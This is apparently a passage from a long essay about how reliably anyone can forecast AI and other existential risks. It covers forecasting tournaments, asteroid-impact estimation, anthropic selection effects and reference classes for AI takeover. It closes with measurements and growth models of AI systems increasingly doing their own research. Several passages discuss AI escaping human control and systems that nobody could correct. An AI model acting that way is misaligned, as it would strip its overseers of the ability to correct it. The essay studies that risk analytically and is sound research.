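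Forecasters erred in the opposite direction on climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. So telling everyone to expect more technological progress wouldn't fix these forecasts.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving variables or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, perhaps enough to beat the no-change algorithm,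 but not enough to beat the one that extended the trend.

The organisers had hoped that accuracy on short-run questions would show whose long-run estimates to trust. The correlations between the two were all close to zero. The study could have missed a modest correlation, because the participants' scores were close together and 38 questions, some of them closely related, can't reliably separate good forecasters from lucky ones. Still, the track record so far doesn't favour either side of the argument about AI risk. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

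Newer results on AI mostly repeat the pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. A forecast that allowed six to eighteen months for what those leaders expected within six would have done well.

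Researchers have also surveyed computer scientists, economists, superforecasters and others every month since the summer of 2025 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel's experts gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics.

Asking the same question repeatedly provides a little feedback before the answer arrives. Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something, but if you can predict which way they will move next, they should have moved already. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years closer between two surveys held a year apart. One such jump may be a fair response to surprising news, but a long series in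 the same direction would show that the researchers were reacting too slowly, even if the machines never arrived. The panel may eventually allow this test, since it repeated one of its original questions for the first time in its eighth wave (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The test would show whether people update well on the news they get, but not whether that news is relevant to the far future.

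### Does superforecasting show that intuition can handle complexity?

Gregory Lewis, who takes part in forecasting competitions, thinks their results count against people who say they are clueless about the long term. In December 2017 a forecasting site asked whether any EU country besides Britain would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. The question covered 27 countries, each with its own politics, and Lewis knew little about most of them. The day after it opened, he estimated the chance at 10% without doing any research. No country scheduled a referendum. Someone who thought the question too complicated to estimate would have had no reason to accept an even bet against a referendum, and so would have missed an easy profit.

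Lewis does clearly better than chance over many such questions, and so does the typical forecaster on the site. He argues that these questions share the features that supposedly make the far future hopeless to forecast: the evidence bears on the answer only through long chains of doubtful inferences, many considerations interact, and forecasters have surely missed some important ones. Yet the numerical estimates they make from their overall impression are informative. He thinks the far future differs from these questions only in degree.

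Forecasters can start from base rates, and Lewis admits that his 10% came mostly from them, but he says that forecasters often have to go well beyond them. In early 2019 you could look up how long White House chiefs of staff usually last, and how long anyone lasted under Donald Trump. These gave different answers, and you could not look up how much to adjust for a rumour that the president was unhappy with his current chief of staff.

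DiGiovanni accepts that this is some evidence for intuition, and that superforecasting is impressive. His main reply is that the questions superforecasters answer depend on familiar mechanisms, such as politicians bargaining or presidents losing patience, and an unforeseen event usually changes the timing or the details. The value of the far future may depend on kinds of mechanisms we haven't thought of, which could lead to outcomes of very different value. Skill at weighing familiar considerations doesn't show that a person's overall judgement accounts for these unknown mechanisms.

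He also points out that superforecasters' estimates of AI risk differ by several orders of magnitude even after long debate, which they shouldn't if intuition could weigh the mechanisms precisely. This argument is weaker. Although two people who put the risk at 0.1% and 10% can't both be calibrated, they may still agree that a certain precaution reduces it. For DiGiovanni's argument to work, they must be unable to tell whether it does. The tournament can't settle this because its participants forecast what would happen, not which actions would help.

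In July 2026 several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on a standard test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). A human forecaster who works with one of the companies involved argues in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the models' great advantage is that they can support almost every part of a forecast with historical base rates and detailed analysis. He now thinks that hard-to-quantify judgement matters less in forecasting than he used to believe, and that people often use it in place of analysis they have no time to do.

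This result suggests that a quick human impression can stand in for a week of research. But if superforecasters do well because their intuitions approximate an analysis of past cases, their success gives us little reason to trust intuition where there are no such cases.

Lewis is right that complexity alone doesn't make judgement useless. But every question on which he and the superforecasters proved their skill was about familiar institutions with plenty of precedents. If questions without precedents differ from these only in degree, we need to know how quickly accuracy falls as precedents run out, and the forecasting competitions weren't designed to measure that.

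### Substitutes for waiting

In **reciprocal scoring**, you pay forecasters to predict what other forecasters will say, so you can score them the same day instead of waiting decades for the outcome. Two teams work separately, and each tries to guess the other's median forecast. If you expect the other team to try hard to find the truth, your best strategy is to do the same.

Two teams with the same blind spot will both get excellent scores. If everyone says 1% and the truth is 10%, the scores won't reveal the error. The method deals particularly badly with unawareness, because a possibility nobody has thought of won't appear in anyone's forecast.

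The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the 2022 tournament, the participants who best predicted the others' answers also gave lower estimates of every kind of catastrophic risk. They may have predicted well because their views were typical, not because they were better at judging the risks. People tend to assume that others think as they do, and that assumption is accurate for anyone with typical views. Karger and colleagues found that those most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. Reciprocal scoring can correct that mistake by calibrating people's beliefs about what their colleagues think, but it calibrates their beliefs about the world only as far as those colleagues are right.

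**Early indicators.** People who disagree about 2100 might agree on an indicator that would show by 2030 who is right. This works only if their forecasts for that indicator differ. In the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both sides expect the same observations, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the observations can't settle the disagreement.

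Some observations could be more informative, but they have to be surprising. Moving the median superforecaster from 0.38% to the experts' 3% would take an observation about eight times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. A forecaster's present estimate has to equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates they might hold later, so a superforecaster at 0.38% can give such an observation at most a 13% chance. This superforecaster will therefore most likely see nothing dramatic while waiting and become slightly less worried.

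Indicators are more useful for calibrating beliefs about timing, such as when powerful AI will arrive, than beliefs about the value of the far future. Sarma and colleagues, for example, suggest that planners should rethink any assumption of slow progress once AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks by themselves. Using an indicator to judge the value of the far future would require already knowing how the two are connected, which is the point in dispute.

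People choosing between actions want to know what would happen if they took each one, and researchers have begun to ask forecasters these conditional questions. METR (2025), a group that tests AI systems, had 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predict how much AI would speed up its own development, and how that would affect society, under several hypothetical conditions. But a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If a government passes a regulation, forecasts of what would have happened without it can't be scored.

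A worse problem is that the condition is itself evidence about the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that AI is dangerous. If it is, legislators have an 80% chance of noticing and passing a regulation. If it isn't, they have a 20% chance of passing one anyway. Dangerous AI causes a catastrophe 20% of the time without the regulation and 15% of the time with it, and harmless AI never does. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would then report a 12% chance of catastrophe if the regulation passes and a 4% chance if it doesn't. The regulation cuts the risk by a quarter, but you might conclude from these forecasts that it triples the risk.

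Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) lists conditional and causal questions among those AI forecasters have not yet shown they can handle. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Human and AI forecasters could usefully practise by predicting the effects of policies that many cities or countries adopt at different times or, better still, at random. This is the closest they could get to feedback on choosing actions, but it would calibrate them only on what ordinary policies do within a few years, and nobody could extend that calibration to effects that no one will observe.

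**Models that have read only old text.** If a language model has seen nothing written after a certain date, researchers can ask it to forecast events that have since happened and score it immediately. So far they have mostly done this over short periods, with ordinary models and questions that resolved after the models' training data ended. The main difficulty is keeping the answers out of what the model reads. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes one system that did well on 177 past questions, but a critic who tried a different set couldn't reproduce the result. The system's cutoff date may have been mistaken, or it may have found articles that a search engine had misdated. Another system slightly beat the superforecasters on past questions, but its makers found leaked information in 1.65% of its search results.

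In principle, you could go much further by training a model only on text written up to 1950 and asking it thousands of questions about 1975 and 2000. You would have a record of long-range forecasts within a week. This would avoid most of Muehlhauser's complaints, since you could ask precise questions and require probabilities. It would calibrate the model rather than its users, but people could learn which methods of reasoning work over 50 years and adopt them.

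Whoever writes the questions knows what happened, and the questions can give it away. Asking the model of 1950 how many people will use a worldwide computer network in 2000 reveals a development it would probably have missed. A better test of unawareness would be to ask it which policies of 1950 would do the most good by 2000, have it list its reasons, and count how often the deciding factor was missing from the list. Even then, there would be only one history to check against, and the answers to thousands of questions might all depend on the same war or invention.

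Some fields have kept their basic assumptions for centuries, while others have replaced them every few decades. If forecasters used the same methods in many such fields, you could see how much accuracy falls as upheavals become more common. A 1980 forecast of 6.35 billion people in 2000 was only about 3% too high, and demography kept its basic assumptions over those twenty years. Forecasts about borders and nuclear weapons give two more data points. As the time horizon lengthened, error grew 2.5 times as fast in the border forecasts as in the nuclear ones.

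This comes closest to testing what Lewis and DiGiovanni disagree about, because it treats unfamiliarity as a matter of degree. The most valuable finding would be whether forecasters widen their stated ranges at the right rate as a field becomes less stable. If they do, we should take them more seriously when they say that an action probably helps the far future, and less seriously if their ranges stay narrow. But someone would still have to judge how unstable the far future is compared with these fields, and it may well be less stable than any of them.

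Tetlock and colleagues think the deepest weakness of their study is that history runs only once, so nobody can know whether the risk of nuclear war was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. They suggest that forecasters practise on simulations of complex systems, such as battlefields or financial markets. Running a simulation ten thousand times and counting how often a war breaks out gives forecasters the true probability and plenty of quick feedback. But they are learning to predict the simulation, and they will be calibrated about the world only if the simulation's designers already understood how the world works.

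## When theory and indirect evidence can replace repeated trials

Simulations of asteroid impacts meet this requirement because astronomers understand how asteroids move. Nobody has seen a kilometre-wide asteroid hit the Earth, so nobody has a record of predicting such impacts. Astronomers can still estimate how often they happen, and very different methods give nearly the same answer. So understanding a mechanism (DiGiovanni's condition A) can sometimes make up for not having a track record (his condition B).

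### How astronomers estimate the risk from asteroids

The first step is to estimate how many asteroids and comets come near the Earth, including undiscovered ones. Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024), in *NEOMOD 3*, used more than 15,000 objects that one survey detected between 2013 and 2022. A telescope misses objects that are faint or in the wrong part of the sky, so the researchers placed imaginary objects on every kind of orbit and calculated what share of them the survey would have detected. If it would have detected a quarter of some type, there are about four times as many as it found. A small pale object can look as bright as a large dark one, so they also estimated how reflective the objects are, using 428 that an infrared satellite had observed. They concluded that about 830 near-Earth objects are wider than a kilometre and about 20,000 are wider than 140 metres, with margins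 of error of 10% or less.

Gravity determines the paths of near-Earth objects, so a computer can follow them and count the collisions. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) simulated 5 million objects, three of which hit the Earth. At that rate, the estimated 22,800 real objects wider than 140 metres would produce one impact about every 11,000 years. Nesvorný and colleagues put the interval at 19,000 to 24,000 years. With only three simulated hits, chance could easily explain the difference.

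Small impacts happen often enough to test predictions. Satellites record objects exploding in the atmosphere, and those about 10 metres wide arrive once every 10 years, give or take a factor of two. *NEOMOD 2* (2023), an earlier version of the model, predicted one every 17 years.

The number of objects also falls fairly regularly as size increases. Between a kilometre and 140 metres, each halving of the diameter roughly triples the number of objects. Very large objects are rarer than this rule implies. Extending it upwards would give about 110 impacts per billion years by objects wider than 5 kilometres, but the true figure is probably about 30. Astronomers don't have to extrapolate from small asteroids to large ones, because large ones are the easiest to see.

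The Moon's craters provide an independent check. The Earth is about 13.4 times as large a target as the Moon, so it should be hit about 13.4 times as often. According to *The steady state population of Earth's minimoons of lunar provenance* (2025), telescope surveys imply that an object at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about every 650,000 years. That is 11.8 times the rate of impacts on the Moon that other researchers had worked out from its craters, with a margin of error of 1.8. The expected ratio falls within that margin, which is reassuring because craters also record objects that telescopes might miss, such as very dark ones or visitors from other solar systems.

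Once astronomers find a particular asteroid, they can stop relying on averages. In December 2024 they discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, and at first gave it a little over a 1% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Discover Magazine's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Strike the Moon in 2032* reports that the figure rose to 3.1% by February 2025, before further observations ruled out an impact. Estimates often rise like this before falling, because new observations shrink the region where the asteroid might be, and the Earth takes up a growing share of that region as long as it remains inside. The asteroid still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon until the Webb telescope observed it in February 2026, and NASA now expects it to miss by 21,200 kilometres (Associated Press' *No chance asteroid will slam into the moon in 2032, NASA says* (2026)).

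These estimates are trustworthy because everyone agrees on the mechanism and astronomers can collect data that bear directly on the unknown quantity without waiting for a disaster. Someone who had been terrified of the asteroid 2024 YR4 and someone who had never taken it seriously would both have concluded after the same few observations that it would not hit Earth.

### Evidence that favours neither side

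Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change your mind. In terms of odds, it is:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

Suppose Ann thinks an asteroid has a 1% chance of hitting the Earth (odds of 1 to 99) and Bob thinks it has a 50% chance (1 to 1). They then learn of an observation that is 100,000 times more likely if the asteroid is going to miss than if it is going to hit. Ann's odds of an impact fall to about 1 to 10 million, and Bob's fall to 1 to 100,000. Bob's odds are still 99 times Ann's, but both now think an impact is very unlikely.

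If the observation is equally probable either way, the likelihood ratio is 1. Ann stays at 1% and Bob at 50%, even after a thousand such observations.

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that we are in this position with AI. It calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable scientific frameworks would give nearly the same figure from the available evidence. The risk of a giant asteroid impact is canonical because routine observations make everyone's estimates converge. The risk that AI destroys humanity is not canonical, because a theory that predicts disaster and one that predicts a good outcome can both fit everything that has happened so far.

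Averaging over many theories instead of choosing one still requires deciding how much weight to give each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pessimistic theories imply an 80% chance of disaster and optimistic ones 5%. Someone who finds the pessimistic theories ten times as plausible will arrive at 73%, and someone who finds the optimistic ones ten times as plausible will arrive at 12%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 will not bring their estimates any closer together. The author argues that preferring simpler theories doesn't help much either, because a theory that is simple to state in one framework's concepts may be very complicated in another's. The author accepts that some numbers are still more reasonable than others, since there is a limit to how hard it can be to translate one framework into another.

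The essay borrows an idea from economics called partial identification. Suppose you poll a city, 20% of people refuse to answer, and 60% of those who answer say yes. The share of the whole city in favour could be anywhere from 48% to 68%, depending on how the people who refused would have answered. Polling ten times as many people won't narrow that range if a fifth of them still refuse. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes the field as the study of difficulties that remain however large the sample grows, and says many researchers still prefer to report a single number.

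Evidence can even make people disagree more. In the essay's example, an AI company releases a model that finds a large number of unknown security flaws. Someone who expects AI to escape human control concludes that its abilities are growing faster than our safeguards, and becomes more worried. Someone else sees the release as a warning that will prompt governments to act, and becomes less worried.

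A commenter on the essay objected that strong evidence is all around us. The inhabitants of a planet that no meteor has ever hit could still use physics and geology to work out what would happen if they saw one the size of the Moon heading straight for them. Similarly, the commenter said, people who argue about AI appeal to models of how algorithms, economies and governments work, which we can check against ordinary experience. The commenter added that a perfect reasoner with unlimited patience could settle the matter from what we already know, if necessary by simulating a million civilisations as they build superintelligence.

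The author replied that the aliens agree about how meteors work, but people who disagree about AI disagree about the mechanism itself. Both sides can accept whatever we learn about algorithms and economics and still disagree about the part that nobody has tested.

I think the author's argument proves too much.

Someone could propose that gravity will work normally until 2031 and then change, sending an otherwise harmless asteroid into the Earth. This theory fits every past observation as well as ordinary physics does, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. We ignore it because nearly everyone finds it absurdly contrived. Rival theories can fit all the data in other fields too, but AI is unusual because reasonable people disagree about which of the untested theories are contrived.

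The theories people actually hold about AI also don't fit the evidence equally well, as the superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress showed. Someone who was relaxed about AI because they expected slow progress can now switch to a theory that progress will be fast but safe. But they gave that theory little weight before, so their overall view should lose credibility relative to the views of people who expected fast progress all along. Weak evidence can also add up, as it does over many safe trials, so the essay's argument works only if the combined evidence stays close to neutral.

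The commenter's point doesn't help people who have to rely on their own intuitions, though it may well be right about a perfect reasoner. We can learn a fair amount from everyday evidence about how fast AI is improving and how companies respond to competition. It is much less informative about how systems far more capable than people would behave once nobody could correct them, because we would have to extrapolate from today's systems using disputed theories.

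As a remedy, the essay proposes that the two sides agree in advance on an event that would have to precede a catastrophe, and on which way it should move their estimates. This is sensible, but the tournament's participants had trouble finding indicators they disagreed about.

The essay's second argument is about definitions. People often define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. However long you watch a simulated future, you can't confirm that a loss is permanent, because humanity might recover later. The essay proves that any rule a computer can apply in finite time will therefore misclassify some futures. But the error could be extremely small, and the argument doesn't apply to questions like whether any humans will be alive in 2070.

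### Three routes to a probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right, and that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

**Induction** estimates an event's probability from how often similar events have happened. A car insurer looks at past accidents among similar drivers, and its estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it includes. Similar cases are harder to choose for political events. In 2015 you could have treated a Greek exit from the euro as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, and each would have given you a different set of past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI extinction differs from these examples only in degree, but they think it is so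 unlike anything in the past that induction doesn't work.

You also can't count an event until you have thought of it. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that regulators of medicines mostly know which harms to look for. Doctors can identify liver damage, for example, with a laboratory test and count the cases. But many of the harms advanced AI might cause are ones nobody has imagined yet.

**Deduction** derives the probability from a model of how the world works. In one story, Sherlock Holmes announces before a stakeout that he has exactly a two-thirds chance of catching his man. He can be this precise because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon. The closest equivalent for AI is an attempt to estimate how much computation a human brain performs and predict from that when machines will match people. Narayanan and Kapoor consider its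 assumptions much shakier than those behind asteroid models, and even if they were sound, we couldn't infer from them whether people would lose control of the machines.

The remaining basis for a forecast is **subjective judgement**, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesswork. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Their reasons were mostly speculation about how a disaster might unfold. A forecaster who gives a number without explaining it still needs some inductive or deductive basis for it.

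In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) agrees that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophes. But he thinks expert judgement may be the best evidence available, and that analysts can ask experts for something other than a single probability.

Most good estimates combine the three routes, so each route looks weaker than it is when treated separately. The asteroid estimate uses counts of objects, the theory of gravity, and a judgement that astronomers haven't overlooked anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor say that you can't use a model to calculate the probability that the model itself is wrong. This is true of asteroid models too, but astronomers would probably have noticed a serious mistake in those by looking at the Moon's craters. Estimates of AI risk rely far more on judgement, and we have no comparable way to check them.

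### Choosing a reference class

Zach Freitas-Groff tried to find reference classes for AI anyway. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected dozens of figures and sorted them into groups. These are the ones that bear on the chance of extinction or serious failure over fifty years:

| Reference class | Lowest figure | Highest figure | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that encounter a far more capable new species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
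| Inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products with serious defects | almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Existing AI systems | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Other alleged threats of human extinction | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |

Depending on how he combined them, he estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. He intends these figures as starting points for people to adjust in light of more specific arguments.

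The row on inventions shows how much the estimate depends on choices that have little to do with AI. No invention has wiped out humanity, so the observed frequency is zero. To get a more cautious figure, Freitas-Groff uses a standard formula that in effect adds half a catastrophe and half a non-catastrophe to the record. The formula gives 0.5/8, or about 6%, if you count seven broad categories of threatening invention, and 0.5/81, or about 0.6%, if you count eighty individual inventions. Grouping inventions into broad categories makes the next one look ten times as dangerous, even though the history is the same.

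Critics call this sort of exercise "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a high or low figure depends on. For example, people who compare AI to the arrival of humans among other animals should be more worried than people who compare it to past inventions.

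His results support Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion more than their reasoning. The highest estimate is about 1,700 times the lowest, whereas the two estimates for asteroids wider than 140 metres differ by about a factor of two. Still, most of the reference classes are evidence against being sure that AI will kill everyone, and several are evidence against dismissing the possibility altogether.

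The reference classes in the table show only how often things went wrong, so they provide almost no evidence about which actions would help. To learn that from a reference class, you would need past cases in which people took similar precautions against similar dangers.

Another approach is to break the problem into more familiar parts. James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026) lists thirteen ways superintelligence might go wrong and matches each with historical cases of a similar pattern. Such cases are good evidence that a mechanism is real, but they can't show how often it leads to disaster, because someone looking for precedents collects cases where the pattern appeared and has no reason to count those where it didn't.

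### Catastrophes that leave no witnesses

Another reason to be careful with the fact that no invention has wiped out humanity is that, if one had, nobody would be here to compile the list. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes the historical record look safer than it should.

Suppose a giant volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in some period, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving one. Among a thousand planets like ours, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. Adding the 500 planets without an eruption gives 550 planets with people on them, of which only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption is therefore 5.5 times the rate in the survivors' records. This factor grows as the event becomes more deadly, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history can't give us any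 confidence about events that would certainly have killed everyone.

*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) applies the same reasoning to events that would destroy a whole region of space. If intelligent life takes billions of years to evolve, anyone who looks back will see billions of years without such an event, however common such events are.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) thinks this is a mistake. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, he accepts that survivors will tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest. But survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and he argues that the two effects cancel out.

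You can check this with a small example. Eruptions still kill everyone 90% of the time, and you want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2 or 1/11. Your planet's record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, which your ancestors survived.

- **Survival favours the lower rate.** The chance of getting through a period alive is 55% at the higher rate and about 92% at the lower one. Over 11 periods, this favours the lower rate by about 281 to 1.
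- **The eruption favours the higher rate.** Among planets whose people survive, a record with exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as probable at the higher rate.
- **Together they favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1.** This is exactly the ratio you would get if eruptions were harmless, or if you flipped a coin 11 times, saw one head and asked whether the chance of heads was 1/2 or 1/11.

The disagreement is about whether your own survival counts as evidence. If you leave it out, the same record favours the *higher* rate by 3.9 to 1.

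Survival should sometimes be left out of the evidence. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are no evidence for the diet, because he would have found centenarians anyway. But if he had picked ten people on the diet at random when they were young and all of them had reached 100, that would be strong evidence for it. Thomas thinks our situation is more like the second case. He imagines a Martian who was never in danger and who studies the Earth's history from a distance. She could have discovered that everyone on Earth had died, so her evidence has no anthropic shadow (the bias that arises because people can only observe histories they survived), and she should conclude from the record that the rate of catastrophes that kill everyone is low. People on Earth have the same record, and Thomas sees no reason why they should draw a different conclusion.

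This argument is persuasive, but it depends on how we should reason about our own existence, which philosophers still dispute. On some views, learning which person you are favours hypotheses in which fewer people exist, which changes the calculation even for the Martian. Thomas replies that ordinary reasoning about coins shouldn't depend on how many people a coin flip would create.

Some estimates of natural risk depend heavily on whether we treat our survival so far as something we were bound to observe. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. In a calculation Thomas discusses, surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the annual extinction risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000. But if we were bound to observe our survival, it could provide little or no evidence for the lower risk.

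It makes little difference for asteroids, because astronomers can count the ones still in orbit, and the impacts that made the Moon's craters didn't threaten anyone on Earth. It also makes little difference for superintelligence, because humanity has never lived alongside one and so has no record of survival for a selection effect to distort. Even if Thomas is right, we can learn very little from our long history about whether we would survive a superintelligence.

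## The development of superintelligence

People already work every day with the systems that may lead to superintelligence. They can measure what these systems can do, how they behave, and how much of the work of building new ones they already do, but they can't yet observe AI improving itself beyond the human level, the behaviour of systems whose work humans can't check, or how governments and companies would respond. DiGiovanni's argument depends on how little people can infer about these later stages from current systems.

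### What people can measure now

A common measure of an AI system's capability is the length of the tasks it can complete, judged by how long they would take a skilled person. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the trend for software tasks that a model completes about half the time. In March 2024 the best Claude model could manage tasks of about four minutes, and two years later the best one could manage tasks of 12 hours. The length used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four, so people who predict this trend can check their predictions within months.

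The share of AI research done by AI itself is harder to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, presents an index of it, in which Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used internal records, including Slack messages, to rate the work on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. At the lowest level AI plays no part, and at the highest it finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without human involvement. "Leads" is one level below the highest and means that AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. No area of the work reached the highest level.

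Such a steep rise is unlikely to be an artefact of the method, but the exact figure is less reliable because Anthropic used its own models for the rating. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method.

You also can't work out how much faster research goes from AI's share of the work alone. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. If AI made 90% of the work ten times as fast, research would go about 5.3 times as fast, and people would spend more than half their time on the remaining 10%. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review that code.

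Other measures of the speedup have similar problems. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, a figure the company says almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. A commenter on an analysis by Kwa pointed out that if half of research is unavoidable work other than coding, faster coding can at most double the useful output. So either AI has sped up the other half too, or much of the extra code contributes less to research than the old code did.

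In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with AI compared with what they would produce without it, and the median answer was about four times as much. METR (2026), in a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, objected to the small sample and the framing of such a survey, and noted that earlier research had struggled to get calibrated answers to similar questions. Calibration is difficult because an engineer who uses AI never sees how long the same job would have taken without it, so even daily practice doesn't provide the necessary feedback.

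The most informative study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). The estimate relies partly on an index combining many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). The researchers were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the cause. They attributed about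 80% of the speedup to AI, but said this figure was very uncertain.

METR also warned that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in April 2024, when the best score on its public index began to rise about 90% faster. This was roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results). So a doubling of the pace isn't enough to establish what caused it, and outsiders mostly have to take METR's word that AI caused this one.

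AI's abilities are also uneven. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude averaged a threefold speedup, and by April 2026 it achieved a speedup of about 52-fold. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

Research depends on choosing what to do next, a skill that is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked it for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whose suggestion was better. The best model beat the human 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

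### Would progress accelerate or fade?

Nobody has seen AI research continue without human researchers, so estimates of how fast it would go rely on models of growth. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which speeds up progress. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each improvement takes more work than the last.

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The quality of the software is how much capability it gets out of a given amount of computing, and each time the quality doubles, AI does twice as much research per month. Let **r** be the number of times quality doubles whenever the total amount of research done so far doubles. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Since the research also goes twice as fast, each doubling takes this long:

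**time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2**

If r is 1, the two effects cancel and quality doubles at a steady pace. If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and if r is below 1, each is slower. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take six months.

| r | Time taken by the tenth doubling | Time until software is 1,000 times better | Time until software is a million times better |
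|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7 years | 27 years | about 550 years |
| 0.9 | 1 year | 7 years | 23 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 3.4 months | 3.8 years | 5.9 years |
| 1.5 | 3 weeks | 2.2 years | 2.4 years |

Raising r from 0.9 to 1.1 cuts the wait for a millionfold improvement from 23 years to about 6. When r is above 1, the equation implies infinite quality after a finite time. That is impossible, so at some point r must fall or progress must hit a physical limit, but nobody knows how far away that point is.

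This model leaves out experiments, which take computing power as well as labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple formula in which the two matter about equally, so doubling labour alone raises research output by a factor of about 1.4. With this formula, progress in the model accelerates only when r is above 2. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 12% longer than the last instead of 21% less. But better software might let researchers learn as much from smaller experiments, which would bring the threshold back down towards 1. So even people who agree about r can disagree about whether there will be an explosion.

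To estimate r from history, you could compare how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew over a long period of steady growth. Suppose software quality doubled every 8 months. If effort doubled every 12 months, r would be 1.5, but if effort doubled every 6 months, r would be 0.75. These numbers are invented, but effort is hard to measure accurately enough to tell such cases apart. You have to combine researchers of very different ability with the chips they use for experiments, and companies keep much of this information secret. You also have to separate better software from larger training runs. Even a perfect estimate would describe human researchers working on past problems, and r may change as AI takes over the research and the problems get harder.

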